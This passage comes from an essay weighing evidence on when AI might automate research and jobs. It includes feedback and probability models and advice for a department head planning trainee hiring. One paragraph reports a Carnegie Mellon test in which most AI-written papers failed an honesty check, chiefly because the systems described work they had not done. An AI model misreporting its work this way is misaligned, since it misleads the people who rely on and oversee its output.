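Even so, some effects on employment have appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. Companies may prefer blaming AI to admitting that business is bad, so the figure is better evidence of what they said than of what caused the cuts. AI can also create work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork,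 finds larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects.

### AI systems in the search for missing ideas

If current AI systems can speed up AI research, the missing ideas may come sooner than past experience suggests. Bouchard argues that AGI could not invent itself, because people would first have to invent an AI that can invent things, and nobody has. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar view, that current architectures can neither reach AGI nor invent the architectures that would.

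Her argument counts against an AI making the discovery alone. But a person can have the idea while machines do much of the testing. Since the value of an idea like the transformer becomes clear only in large experiments, cheaper testing could lead to a discovery sooner, even if no AI ever has a good idea of its own.

This help appears to be growing, judging by the companies' figures. Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent services a day at list prices, so researchers there evidently find agents useful. TechRadar notes, however, that the increases in research activity OpenAI reports don't establish that science is moving faster.

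Outside tests have found serious weaknesses in the part that matters most for Bouchard's claim. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence that AI cannot yet do so.

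A larger test at Carnegie Mellon University, described by Inc. Russia, gave nine systems 15 open problems in physics, chemistry and related fields. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who supplied the problems, and about 114 failed a check of scientific honesty, most often because they described work the system had not done. GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the best performer, and human scientists agreed with its judgements of scientific quality only about two thirds of the time. But bias towards its own work could hardly explain why all 135 papers fell short.

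So the evidence supports Bouchard on invention and goes against her on assistance. How much the assistance matters depends on whether it feeds on itself. Suppose that one unit of progress in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further $r$ units, which produce $r^2$ more, and so on. For $r$ below 1, the total is

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

If $r$ is 0.5, the feedback doubles the original gain and then dies out. If $r$ is 0.9, it multiplies the gain by ten, and if $r$ is 1 or above, the total has no limit. Cunningham and colleagues find that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, which corresponds to an $r$ below 1. That rules out a runaway process for now, but the discovery rate could still increase a lot. The feedback also makes long forecasts more uncertain, because when $r$ is near 1, a small rise in it greatly increases the total.

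### From "unknown" to "not soon"

An unknown date leaves a wide range that includes the next five years, so "not soon" needs separate evidence.

Such evidence can exist, because automation takes longer than discovery. Let $W$ be the wait for the last missing idea, $B$ the time needed to build a dependable product from it, and $A$ the time firms need to adopt it. Automation comes within five years only if

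$$W + B + A \le 5$$

Lindy's rule, counting from the transformer, gives a 36 per cent chance of another advance of that size within five years. If building and adoption together take four years, the advance has to come within one year to affect automation within those five years, and the chance drops to 10 per cent. If two such advances are needed, the chance is 13 per cent without the delay and 1 per cent with it.

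This makes "not soon" a reasonable position for work that needs new ideas. But the low figure comes from claims about engineering, firms and the number of missing ideas, and each claim needs its own support. The four years are an assumption. DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's first reasoning model in about four months, and a firm that already uses agents may be able to switch to a better model in an afternoon. A new kind of system that needed different hardware and safety approval could take far longer.

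The calculation also leaves out work that AI can automate without a research breakthrough. Somebody who is 80 per cent sure of premise 3 still has a 20 per cent probability to spread over dates that depend on ordinary engineering. Much of the engineering needed to automate an analyst's charts and routine data work is already done.

### Planning five years ahead

The head of an analysis department may have to decide how many trainees to take on for a five-year programme. If she thinks automation is not coming soon, she should hire almost as usual. Sarma and colleagues connect this view with avoiding the downsides of overpreparation. She should still change what the trainees learn, because AI can already make a basic chart and will probably take over more of the defined tasks.

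If she thinks the date is unknown, she should look for precautions that cost little if nothing happens. Let $L$ be the loss that a precaution would prevent if automation came within the five years, $p$ the probability that it does, and $c$ the cost of the precaution. It is worth taking when

$$pL > c$$

At a probability of 10 per cent, she should pay up to a tenth of the possible loss to guard against it, for example by taking on trainees in yearly groups instead of committing to all of them now. At Bouchard's 1 in 1,000, she should pay no more than a thousandth. The two readings therefore differ about a hundredfold in how much she should pay, although both start from the same ignorance about when discoveries will come.

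A department head who thinks present AI methods are enough should reorganise the department now. Her main risk is dismissing people before the systems can replace them. Anyone who expects AI to become capable quickly but firms to change slowly has a reason to wait for measurable effects on jobs, an approach that Sarma and colleagues call a reactive labour policy.

On any of these views, she should expect today's abilities to become much cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. If that continued for five years, the cost would fall by a factor of $4^5$, or about 1,000, and agents that now cost an OpenAI researcher $2,400 a day would cost less than $3. The estimate may be too optimistic, and people may spend the savings on larger models. But even a much slower fall would make AI worth using on many tasks where it is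 now too expensive, without any breakthrough.

She can also decide in advance what would change her mind. Sarma and colleagues suggest revising longer forecasts if AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own or automate more than half of AI research. Neither had clearly happened by November 2026. They warn that if AGI comes in the late 2020s, waiting for such evidence may leave too little time to act, so she should start with whatever takes longest to change.
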